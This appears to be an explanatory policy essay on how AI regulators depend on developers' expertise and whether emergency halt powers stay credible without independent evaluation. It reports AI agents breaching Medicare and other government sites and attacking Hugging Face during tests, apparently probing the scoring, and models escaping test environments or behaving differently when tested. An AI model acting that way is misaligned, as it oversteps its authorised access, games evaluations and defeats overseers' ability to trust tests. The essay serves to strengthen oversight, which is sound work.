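# How AI regulators depend on developers' technical expertise, and whether emergency powers stay credible without independent evaluation

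## What are emergency and reserve powers over AI, and what must a regulator know to use them?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other companies build such models, and most people use them over the internet, either through the developer's own service or through products that other firms build on them. Governments have so far regulated these companies mainly by requiring written documentation. In August 2026, the Washington think tank CSIS described in *Toward a Federal Framework* signs of a consensus among lawmakers that developers should have to publish and follow a safety framework, a document that sets out how a developer will assess and limit the risks of its models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both impose this duty.

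A published framework gives officials no way to stop a model that turns out to be dangerous. California Assembly staff made a similar point about a draft of SB 53, which required developers to disclose whether they kept the ability to shut a model down in a critical incident but did not require them to keep it. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to keep that ability, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In September 2026, however, he told state agencies to develop new safety rules, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

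An emergency power is the authority to restrict or halt an AI model immediately, before the ordinary procedure is complete. In that procedure, a regulator gathers evidence, hears the company, decides and gives reasons, and the company can appeal. In an emergency, the regulator issues the order first and these steps follow. A reserve power is a severe power that a regulator keeps for cases where milder measures fail. The usual example is withdrawing a model from the market. The two powers often overlap, but a regulator can use either one alone. A regulator that withdraws a model after two years of proceedings is using a reserve power without an emergency, while one that blocks a single feature overnight is using a fairly mild emergency power.

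Either kind of power can give a regulator leverage, the ability to change what a developer does by using the power or merely by being able to use it. Events in June 2026 may be an example of leverage without direct use. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off foreign users of two of them. Two weeks later, another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq. The article does not claim that the order led to the limited release, but a company is more likely to agree to a request when it has just seen a competitor receive an order.

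### Regulators and evaluators

Here, a regulator is a body that can give a developer orders and enforce them, and an evaluator is one that can investigate a model by testing it, attacking its safeguards and reading the developer's records. One body can do both jobs, and the European Commission has the authority to. Britain has only an evaluator, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models but has no power to restrict them. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, judged that UK AISI had built world-class technical capacity but still depended on companies' voluntary cooperation and had no connection to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

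In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the British government justified creating the institute by arguing that governments needed to understand AI better to regulate it effectively, and that only governments could run some tests, because questions of national security require access to very sensitive information. But the body that evaluates AI may not be the right one to regulate it. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for release and intervene when someone identifies a harm. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, from the Tony Blair Institute, argued that UK AISI should not become that regulator, since it would risk its standing as a trusted technical body. A country could follow both recommendations by setting up a regulator alongside the evaluator, but it would then need a way to get worrying test results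 to the official who can act on them.

Independent evaluation means testing by people whom the developer does not employ, select or control, and who have enough access to reach their own finding. Many outside testers meet only part of this definition. A firm that the developer hires has a reason to stay agreeable, because the developer may decline to hire it again. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation non-profit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, as quoted in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A tester who has no ties to the developer but can use only the public chat window lacks sufficient access.

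### Four things to know before ordering a halt

Suppose a company releases an AI model called Tarn. Two weeks later, on a Friday afternoon, a security researcher writes to the regulator. She has found a prompt that bypasses Tarn's safeguards and gets it to write code for breaking into other people's computers, and she attaches one transcript. The regulator has the legal power to halt Tarn that evening. What would its staff need to know to decide whether to do so?

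Regulators need to know that the model exists and who runs it. Tarn is on public sale, so they can easily learn that it exists, but the developer may not be the only company running it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes how frontier models reach users around the world through cloud services and through secondary firms that build products on them. An order addressed to the developer alone might leave Tarn running on other companies' servers. The developer's staff may also be using a stronger, unreleased successor with the same weakness. Unreleased models can do damage too. The Governor of California, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Under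 the California Legislature's *SB 53*, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, so officials who read them at least learn that there is something to ask about.

The regulator also needs to know what Tarn can do without its safeguards. The researcher's transcript contains attack code, but that could be anything from a textbook exercise to a method no defender has seen. An evaluator could find out by turning off the safeguards, giving Tarn programs with flaws that the evaluator knows but the model has not been shown, and counting how many it finds and exploits without help. Running the same test on older models would show how much of this ability is new. The developer would have to supply a version of Tarn without safeguards for the test.

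Regulators also need a standard for judging how dangerous a capability is. California law, as Jefferson Public Radio summarises it, defines catastrophic risk by a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage. The EU's AI Act uses a looser standard, systemic risk, which the text of *Article 93* at artificialintelligenceact.eu describes as a risk specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities" with a significant impact on the EU market. Transcripts don't show either kind of risk directly, so someone has to infer possible deaths, financial losses or market effects from test scores, which takes separate expertise.

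Safeguards include the refusals that a developer trains into a model, filters that block certain requests or answers, and monitoring that flags suspicious accounts. A jailbreak is a method of getting past them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic distinguished universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities, from narrow ones, which yield some information in particular circumstances. It said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and that probably no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if it is right, every frontier model on the market has safeguards that someone can bypass, and a regulator who treats that as grounds for a halt would have to halt them all.

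The useful questions about Tarn are therefore narrower. Does the researcher's wording work on a hundred other harmful requests, or only on three about the same old program? Could a stranger have found it in an afternoon? Would the developer's monitoring catch someone using it, and can the developer fix the flaw by Saturday morning? If a model is open-weight, meaning that users can download it and run it themselves, the developer cannot fix the copies they already have. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective and selective safeguard, but not necessarily a durable one once a user trains the model further. A safeguard may therefore pass a test on the day of release and fail a month later, after a user has done that training.

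Finally, the staff must ask whether the order would remove the danger. If three rival models write the same code without a jailbreak, halting Tarn would barely hinder attackers and would take a tool away from the people who defend networks. If users have already downloaded the model, an order to the developer comes too late. Even where only one organisation holds a dangerous tool, others may be able to reproduce it. UK AISI has tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information, because the answer affects how much restricting access to the originals helps.

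An order can also have wider effects than its text requires. The US directive of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from the two Anthropic models but did not order a general shutdown, as CADE noted in *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. A regulator who wants to stop one use of Tarn must know beforehand whether the developer is technically able to stop only that use.

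The Friday email fits two opposite situations, and the transcript looks the same in both. A halt would be a mistake if the wording works on only a handful of requests, the code exploits flaws that vendors fixed years ago, and rival models will write it for anyone who asks. A halt would be urgent if the wording works on nearly every request, Tarn finds flaws that nobody knew of, and no other model comes close. An official who has nobody to run the tests is guessing, whether she orders a halt or waits.

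### Who holds which power in December 2026

Of the four governments considered here, only the EU has a power in force that legislators wrote for this purpose. Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission may also issue a request for information, which is a formal demand for documents or answers, and may fine a company solely for refusing it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 91*).

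The US Commerce Department based its June order on existing export-control rules. Mayer Brown's lawyers call it novel to treat an AI model as a controlled item and to treat remote access to one as an export. The department lifted the controls on 30 June (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*), but it could use the same legal theory again.

California officials recommended in November 2026 that the state be given the power, which it now lacks, to order an immediate shutdown of dangerous AI models, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Governor Newsom's administration has since drafted legislation, which he wants passed within 30 days, before he leaves office, Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Newsom had already signed a law in September for certifying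 independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI systems for safety risks, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). In Britain, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation, eWeek reported in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

| | Who can order a halt | Legal basis | Who tests models |
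|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | European Commission | AI Act, Article 93, since 2 August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office |
| United States | Commerce Department | Export-control law, as applied in June 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), under voluntary agreements |
| California | Nobody yet | Draft legislation | Independent verification organisations, once certified |
| United Kingdom | Nobody | None | UK AISI, with developers' voluntary cooperation |

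### When a power is credible

A power's credibility depends on what developers expect the regulator to do, which they can't learn from the legal text alone. The power is credible when they expect the regulator to use it if a model is dangerous and not to use it if the model is safe. Both expectations are necessary because together they determine how much a developer saves by making a model safe. Let p be the developer's estimate of the chance that a dangerous model draws an order, and q its estimate for a safe model. If an order would cost the developer C, making the model safe saves the developer (p − q) × C on average.

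Suppose an order halting a model would cost its developer $100 million. If a strict but ill-informed regulator halts 80% of dangerous models and 70% of safe ones, making a model safe reduces the developer's expected loss by $10 million. If a cautious regulator halts only 30% of dangerous models but just 2% of safe ones, the saving is $28 million. This calculation leaves out factors such as the company's reputation, its legal liability and its own wish not to cause harm, and it treats danger as all-or-nothing when it is really a matter of degree. But if a regulator cannot tell dangerous models from safe ones and halts both at the same rate (p = q), the saving is zero however large the penalty C is, so the threat of an order does nothing for safety.

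The familiar way for a power to fail is that nobody uses it. When developers see dangerous models go unrestricted, p falls towards zero and they stop planning for an order. But disuse alone is poor evidence of failure, because a power that works well may also go unused if developers fix their models before anyone has to order it. To distinguish the two cases, an observer would need to know whether dangerous models went unrestricted while the power was unused, and an evaluator would again have to determine that.

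A power also fails when a government uses it without regard to danger. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the US executive can already pull a model from the market without set criteria, published reasons or a route of appeal. It cites Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force on "super intelligence", who said that the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Developers who believe him would put their effort into staying on good terms with the government, because that, rather than the safety of their models, would decide whether they faced controls. Cato overstates the lack of recourse, since one of Anthropic's customers has sued to overturn the June order, but a lawsuit is slow and the order took effect the day it was issued.

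Anthropic did not object to the power itself. It wrote that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company subject to such orders has an obvious interest in making them hard to issue. California's proposal would also set a high bar, requiring officials to have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk of losing control of the model. This protects safe models and keeps q low, but it also lowers p if the state cannot gather compelling evidence while the threat is still imminent. That is presumably why, under the same proposal, licensed verification organisations would test models continuously and give state regulators their unredacted findings.

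## What do regulators learn only from the developers?

Before the Friday email arrived, the regulator in the Tarn case could have prepared by reading what Tarn's developer had published, reviewing the incidents the company had reported, meeting its engineers or hiring one of them. All of that information would have come from the same company. Once a model is on sale, a regulator can also learn from users who complain about it, researchers who attack it and journalists who write about it. It gets very little of this outside information about an unreleased model.

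### What developers write down

Developers publish a system card with most major releases, describing the tests they ran on the model, the results and the safeguards they added. They also publish their safety frameworks, and some publish risk reports on the models they are currently running. These documents give a regulator test results it could not have produced itself, but it cannot tell from them which tests the company ran but did not report, or how hard the testers tried to draw out a dangerous ability.

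State laws also give officials some confidential documents. Under SB 53, California officials receive quarterly summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* on Mondaq, has nearly the same rule. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that both laws require summaries but not the underlying data, methods or incident logs, and that neither gives officials a way to verify the summaries. If a company wrote that its model showed no dangerous level of autonomy, an official would need to know which tasks the model attempted, how many tries and which tools it had, and how close it came to succeeding in order to judge that claim.

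A company's promises should be easier to check than its risks, as long as the promises are precise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the organisation SaferAI examined how precise they are. They scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

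The researchers wanted each framework to pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for safeguards. For example, a company might promise that if a model scores above a certain level on a hacking test, it will release the model only after the safeguards have withstood a set number of hours of expert attack. An outsider with both results could tell whether the company kept that promise. Most of the frameworks instead use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who makes the final decision. A company that promises only that it "may consider" a pause keeps its word whether or not it pauses. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so if the whole industry lowered its standards together, each could still claim to meet its own.

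Vague wording in a developer's framework matters more once a law refers to the framework. Stelling and colleagues note that under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. That gives companies a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely. Companies can also revise their frameworks, and the researchers found revisions that weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. Without a log of the changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or is backing out of a commitment.

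The percentages warrant some caution because scoring involved judgement, the criteria came from earlier work led by one of the same researchers, and companies have had time to revise their frameworks since 2025. The researchers also scored companies' documents, not their practices, so a careful developer with a vague document would score badly. A regulator that has only the document can't tell that developer from a careless one either.

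### Incident reports and the Medicare breach

Regulators receive incident reports only after something has gone wrong. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours, but both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The regulator receives the developer's account, and does not hear about incidents the developer missed or decided were too minor to count.

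Australia had no such rule in 2026, so companies could decide whether to disclose an incident, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), OpenAI was internally testing an agent, an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, when the agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Ministers later called the damage minor, since the portal held aggregate statistics and no patient records. The case is useful mainly because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructed them from those documents.

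| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Services Australia, which runs Medicare | Prime Minister's office and national cyber officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | Its agent opens the files | Unaware | Unaware |
| By 12 August | Security team has documented the breach | Unaware | Unaware |
| 10 September | Emails Services Australia | Email arrives, and nobody notices it | Unaware |
| 11 September | Waiting for a reply | Staff find the email | Unaware |
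| 15 September | Has offered a briefing and evidence | Staff confirm that the flaw exists | Unaware |
| 19 September | | | Informed |

OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach until August. It then knew for at least 29 days before the Australian government did. The company attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said OpenAI should have told the affected parties much sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

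The government caused part of the delay. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for security tip-offs from the public, and Services Australia's staff took about 36 hours to find the message. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after it was sent. So a country can have a technical body for this kind of event and still leave it uninformed for more than a week after another agency has the facts.

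A legal deadline for reporting would have removed only part of the delay, because it would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach. If the deadline had run from 12 August, a 72-hour rule would have required notice by 15 August and a 15-day rule by 27 August, assuming such a small breach counted as a reportable incident.

Once Services Australia had the email, its staff confirmed the flaw by examining their own system, and they knew what kind of data the portal held. The government had more trouble working out what the agents had done elsewhere. In September, deputy prime minister Richard Marles said that their contact with three other government websites appeared to have been "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the documents released in November show that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data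 from one of those three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare. A few days before the October hearing, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had broken into a New South Wales government website in June, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*.

OpenAI made that disclosure while working back through its own records month by month. The review covers around 50 petabytes of data, uses about 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI's own models do much of the reading. By October, the company had notified more than 100 organisations around the world. A regulator could hardly repeat this search. It would need the records, the computing power and a model good enough to read them, and it would have to decide whether to trust that model to recognise misconduct by a similar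 model.

A company's report that it found nothing is harder still to check. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that the company had found no case of its models interacting with Australian government systems without authorisation, and added, "and we have looked". He may well be right, but the committee had no record of its own to check this against. In August, Services Australia would also have said that it had found no such case involving OpenAI's models.

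### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face noticed first, disclosing on 16 July that someone had attacked it between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face could tell from its own systems that it had been attacked, but it was OpenAI that could trace the attack to a particular internal test, because it had the records of that test.

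Outside investigators added a third kind of knowledge. METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. It also judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face could not have reached that conclusion from its own logs, which would record what the agents did to its systems but not their reasoning. The finding depended on material OpenAI controlled. METR was free to publish its own interpretation, but only OpenAI could know whether METR had seen everything relevant.

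OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach during a wider review of past agent activity, which it began after the attack on Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had been as slow to notice as Services Australia, OpenAI might not have searched its records that summer, and the Australian government might still not know about the breach.

### Meetings and drafting groups

In a meeting, officials can ask questions that a document leaves open, and an engineer can explain why a test result is more or less alarming than it looks. But the company chooses whom to send and what to bring up. Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice of the Medicare breach, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach weeks earlier, although Altman may not have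 known about it. He later declined to appear before the parliamentary inquiry and sent Jason Kwon instead, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

Companies can also influence what officials will be able to learn in future by helping to write the rules. In May 2026, the White House was considering a working group of technology executives and officials to decide how the government should examine new models before release. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that a group designed with the companies under review would not be independent enough. Such a group does help a regulator, since engineers know which tests are possible and what they cost. But a claim that a requirement is impossible is hard to check, because the people who know whether a safeguard would take a month or a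 year to build may work for the company that would have to pay for it.

Regulators can partly check developers' claims by comparing companies. Stelling and colleagues argue that one developer's commitment to a measure is evidence against others' claims that it is impractical or premature. The method fails when no developer has tried the measure, or when all of them share an interest in avoiding it.

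Governments may also have to make concessions to gain access. Australian security agencies have asked the government to let companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models in Australia, so that the country gains "access and influence" over leading systems. Both companies told the inquiry that Australia would need to change its copyright law to encourage such training. Australian rights holders dispute this and want the companies to pay under existing law for the work they use.

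### Hiring from the laboratories, and losing staff to them

A regulator can reduce its dependence on a company's explanations by hiring people who already understand the technology, but there are few of them and most work for the developers. Hatheway writes in an opinion piece that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector, a higher share than a decade ago, when universities led the field. She also writes that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. These figures describe the whole field, so they don't measure how many posts regulators fail to fill.

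Pay is one reason researchers work for AI companies. Universities can't match what the companies offer, as Hatheway notes, and neither can governments. The General Schedule, the pay scale for most US federal staff, has a maximum of a little under $200,000 a year. A leading laboratory can pay an experienced researcher several times that, including shares. Access to computing power is another reason, because researchers who want to study the largest models have few other places to do it.

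People move between AI developers and government in both directions. In 2024, Paul Christiano, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in 2025 and joined Anthropic. Neither move is evidence of anything improper, and the institute would have been weaker if it had turned away everyone with experience at AI labs.

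A recruit from a developer can tell her new colleagues how developers run tests, where a system card is likely to make the model look better than it is, and which records to request. Confidentiality agreements limit how much of this she can share. Her knowledge also goes out of date within months as her former employer trains new models and changes its procedures, and the regulator can't verify her account without going back to the company. Officials who expect to return to industry may also be reluctant to antagonize companies, though this is hard to detect in any single decision.

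### Models that nobody outside has seen

All of these channels work worst for internal deployment, where a company uses a model for its own work without offering it to customers. Such models may be more dangerous than the released versions. Kwon and Casper describe companies that remove the training to refuse harmful requests from models they use internally, because researchers find an unrestricted model more useful. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. The agent that opened the Medicare files was also an unreleased model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public ones, although the company was testing it, not using it for regular work.

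Suppose Tarn's developer has built a stronger successor, which its engineers use to write software. A regulator would normally decide whether the law covers the successor, demand the relevant documents, compare them with the rules and then enforce those rules. Even the first step requires facts that only the developer has: how much computing power went into training the model, what it can do, and whether the engineers are still testing it or already rely on it. If the regulator may demand documents only about models that the law covers, it can't demand the documents it needs to decide whether the law covers the successor.

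Kwon and Casper find the clearest case of this circular dependence in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from 2025. It would require developers of advanced AI to give the Department of Energy, on request, their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But officials can't send a request to a company they don't know about. The bill also bans deployment without compliance, but that ban applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. A company could run a powerful model internally for years in breach of the bill, and officials would find out only from a whistleblower or when the company released it.

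EU law is less clear about models that stay inside the company. The AI Act applies to general-purpose models that a provider has placed on the market. An introductory passage of the Act treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and the Act's definition of putting into service includes a company's own use. Kwon and Casper conclude that most internal models in regular use would probably fall under the Act, but no case has tested this reading. The answer affects how much the Commission learns about a model, because providers that have signed the EU's code of practice must submit a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. For a purely internal model, the Commission mainly gets a high-level description of the company's safety procedures and notice of any serious incident.

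California's and New York's laws both explicitly cover internal use, which avoids some of this uncertainty. Both require developers to review their risk assessments before they use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. New York also makes large developers register and renew their registration every two years, so officials will know which companies to ask, but not which models those companies are running. California has no register, but it protects some employees who report dangers. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law.

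Even a regulator that knows about an internal model may have an outdated picture of it. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the model may be able to do much more than the January assessment suggests. But the company decides which changes are large enough to disclose, and it can treat each day's change as too small. The regulator would then have to wait for the next quarterly summary, which would not include the test data that might show how much the model had changed.

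This circular problem is less severe for famous companies than for obscure ones. Officials can safely assume that OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models, since both companies' chief executives have talked about using AI to build the next generation. But officials don't know which model to ask about, or when. Internal deployment can also generate outside signals, although Kwon and Casper write that it generates none. A model with internet access can leave traces on other people's computers, even during a test. Hugging Face noticed such traces but Services Australia did not, so a regulator that waits for victims to come forward will miss some incidents.

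Kwon and Casper discuss two ways to decide when a regulator should start asking about a model. A law could apply as soon as a company relies on the model for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This matches the danger well, but the regulator depends on the company to report such use honestly. The law could instead apply once the company has used a certain amount of computing power to run the model. That would be easier to verify, but it could cover harmless models that are used heavily and miss dangerous ones that are used rarely.

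### The case for relying on developers

Developers' knowledge is also a good reason for regulators to consult them. Their staff watched the model train, know which safeguards have failed before and can often say within an hour whether a worrying transcript shows something new. An official who refused to speak to them on a Friday evening, to stay independent, would make a worse decision about Tarn. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) opposes most new laws written for particular technologies. He cites earlier scholarship which found that agencies turn to experts in the regulated industry partly because they lack the expertise themselves. He therefore expects large companies to shape the rules, and sees this as a reason for governments to write fewer of them. But the same lack of expertise means that a government which does decide to regulate needs the companies' help to do it well.

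The Medicare case supports this argument. OpenAI's notice was late and went to the wrong inbox, but without it the government would probably have learned nothing. Confidentiality is also legitimate in some cases, because developers have trade secrets to protect, and a regulator that leaked them would afterwards receive less information or have to fight for it.

Even a cooperative developer can only share what it knows, and developers don't always understand their own models. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that oversight rests on the assumption that the overseer can evaluate the system, and that this assumption weakens as AI becomes more capable. Some recent models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, so a company could report its results truthfully and still mislead a regulator. Rost was the only rater of the six AI governance systems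 in his paper, and he offers his broader conclusions as hypotheses. The concern about tests doesn't depend on his ratings, and it applies to outside evaluators as much as to developers.

In November 2026, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare breach. It plans to require companies to report incidents within a fixed time, and to create a regulator that can fine them and evaluate models independently. Companies that report promptly will likely receive some protection from penalties, which should make them more willing to report. The deadline will presumably run from the day a company discovers an incident, so a developer that searches its records as thoroughly as OpenAI eventually did will have more to report than one that does not search.

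## How does reliance on developers change a regulator's leverage?

A regulator that can shut a company down seldom has to, provided the company believes that it would. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) builds a theory of enforcement on this idea, drawing on Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes, coal mines and pharmaceutical companies. It arranges a regulator's measures in an enforcement pyramid. Officials start at the base with persuasion. If that fails, they send a warning letter, then impose a fine, prosecute, suspend the company's licence and, at the top, revoke it. Most cases end with persuasion because both sides know that harsher measures can follow.

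Officials move up and down the pyramid by a rule called tit-for-tat. They cooperate at first, get tougher when the company cheats, and ease off once it complies again. *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* calls this arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement in recent years.

A regulator's moderate powers matter as much as its most drastic one. Ayres and Braithwaite describe agencies whose only real power is to withdraw a licence, for example by taking a television station off the air. Companies know that officials can use such a drastic power only against extraordinary offences, so these agencies may get less cooperation than an agency with several moderate powers. The European Commission has some moderate powers over AI, since it can demand documents and impose fines before it withdraws a model. In June 2026 the US government had voluntary testing agreements and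 an export-control order, but lawmakers had written no powers for AI that fell between the two.

The evidence for the theory is suggestive. A study of 96 Australian regulators found a group of "benign big guns", agencies such as the Reserve Bank that had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than others. A later article, *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, rejects the idea as a general theory of social action, citing research that found nonviolent resistance to regimes twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle. But that research concerns violence, so it has little bearing on whether companies fear losing a licence.

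Tit-for-tat also requires the regulator to notice when a company cheats. A nursing home inspector can walk through the building and talk to residents. Ayres and Braithwaite report that inspectors in the United States and Australia get a useful tip-off from staff on nearly every visit. In coal mines, safety directors sometimes take an inspector aside, point out a hazard that head office won't pay to fix, and ask the inspector to insist that it be fixed. People offer such tips partly because they fear punishment themselves, so an agency that never punishes finds it harder to get the information it would need to punish.

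### What a developer's word is worth

Officials who cannot inspect an AI model have to ask its developer, who has a stake in what they decide. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses this situation mathematically. In it, a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a report that the receiver cannot check. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Because the receiver knows what the sender wants, it discounts the report. The paper shows that the sender will in effect report only a range in which the truth lies, and that its reports can be more informative when the two sides want similar things.

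For example, suppose a model's danger is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The regulator wants restrictions that match the danger exactly, and the developer wants them 10 points looser. If the regulator believed the exact figures it was given, a developer whose model was at 60 would report 50. The regulator would expect this and add 10, so the developer would report 40, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from exact figures.

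The developer can still credibly report whether the danger is above or below 70. The regulator responds with restrictions at the midpoint of the reported range, 35 for "below" and 85 for "above". If the danger is 60, the developer wants restrictions of 50, which is closer to 35, so it truthfully reports "below". If the danger is 80, it wants 70, which is closer to 85, so it truthfully reports "above". But if developers wanted restrictions at least 25 points looser than the regulator does, even this rough report would not be credible, and the regulator would learn nothing by asking.

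A developer's interests can be very far from the regulator's when an emergency halt is possible. If developers of dangerous and safe models all want above all else to avoid an order, they will all give the same assurance. However, a developer that would lose more from a disaster than from a halt has reason to tell the truth. Officials can also give more weight to a report that hurts the company making it. When OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare breach, the agency had little reason to suspect that the company had invented it, although it might still have wondered whether OpenAI was playing it down.

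### When silence counts against a company

Developers can offer more than assurances, because regulators can check some of their evidence. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) are the founding papers on this kind of disclosure. Milgrom's examples include a salesman facing a buyer and a regulated firm facing its regulator. In the model, the firm can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it.

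Suppose five developers each have a test score that officials can verify. If none of them publishes, the regulator treats each model as average, so the developer with the best score gains by publishing it. This lowers the average of the other four, so the next best publishes too, and so on until only the worst is still silent and the regulator can infer that it is the worst. A regulator that assumes the worst about any withheld score will therefore learn every score.

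Milgrom obtains this result by assuming that communication costs nothing and that the regulator can tell when a firm is withholding something. If the regulator cannot tell, the firm can report the favourable findings and withhold the rest. Officials who read a system card usually cannot tell. The Commission's power to fine a company for refusing a request for information helps, because it makes refusal both visible and expensive. But a developer can truthfully answer that it never ran a particular test, and it has a reason not to run the test if it expects bad results.

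Developers can also withhold evidence without losing customers, unless officials are willing to halt a model for lack of evidence. A frontier model normally stays on the market until somebody orders otherwise, whereas a drug company that withholds its trial results cannot sell a drug that needs the regulator's approval first.

Disclosure works best when outsiders can understand what the company hands over. Rost gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is a trade secret, but it is a fairly simple statistical model that any reviewer with statistical training could assess if the owner released it. Disclosure would reveal less about a frontier model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

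### Information capture

Even honest, checkable evidence is of little use to officials who cannot review it in time. Regulated firms can influence a regulator by controlling the facts and expertise it needs, which is called information capture. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, applies the term to one form of this, in which a party gains control over a decision by supplying too much information. When US agencies make a rule, they must consider everything participants submit, and the law sets almost no limit on how much that is. Staff fall behind, and public interest groups that might have picked out the important points drop out because they lack the resources to read it all.

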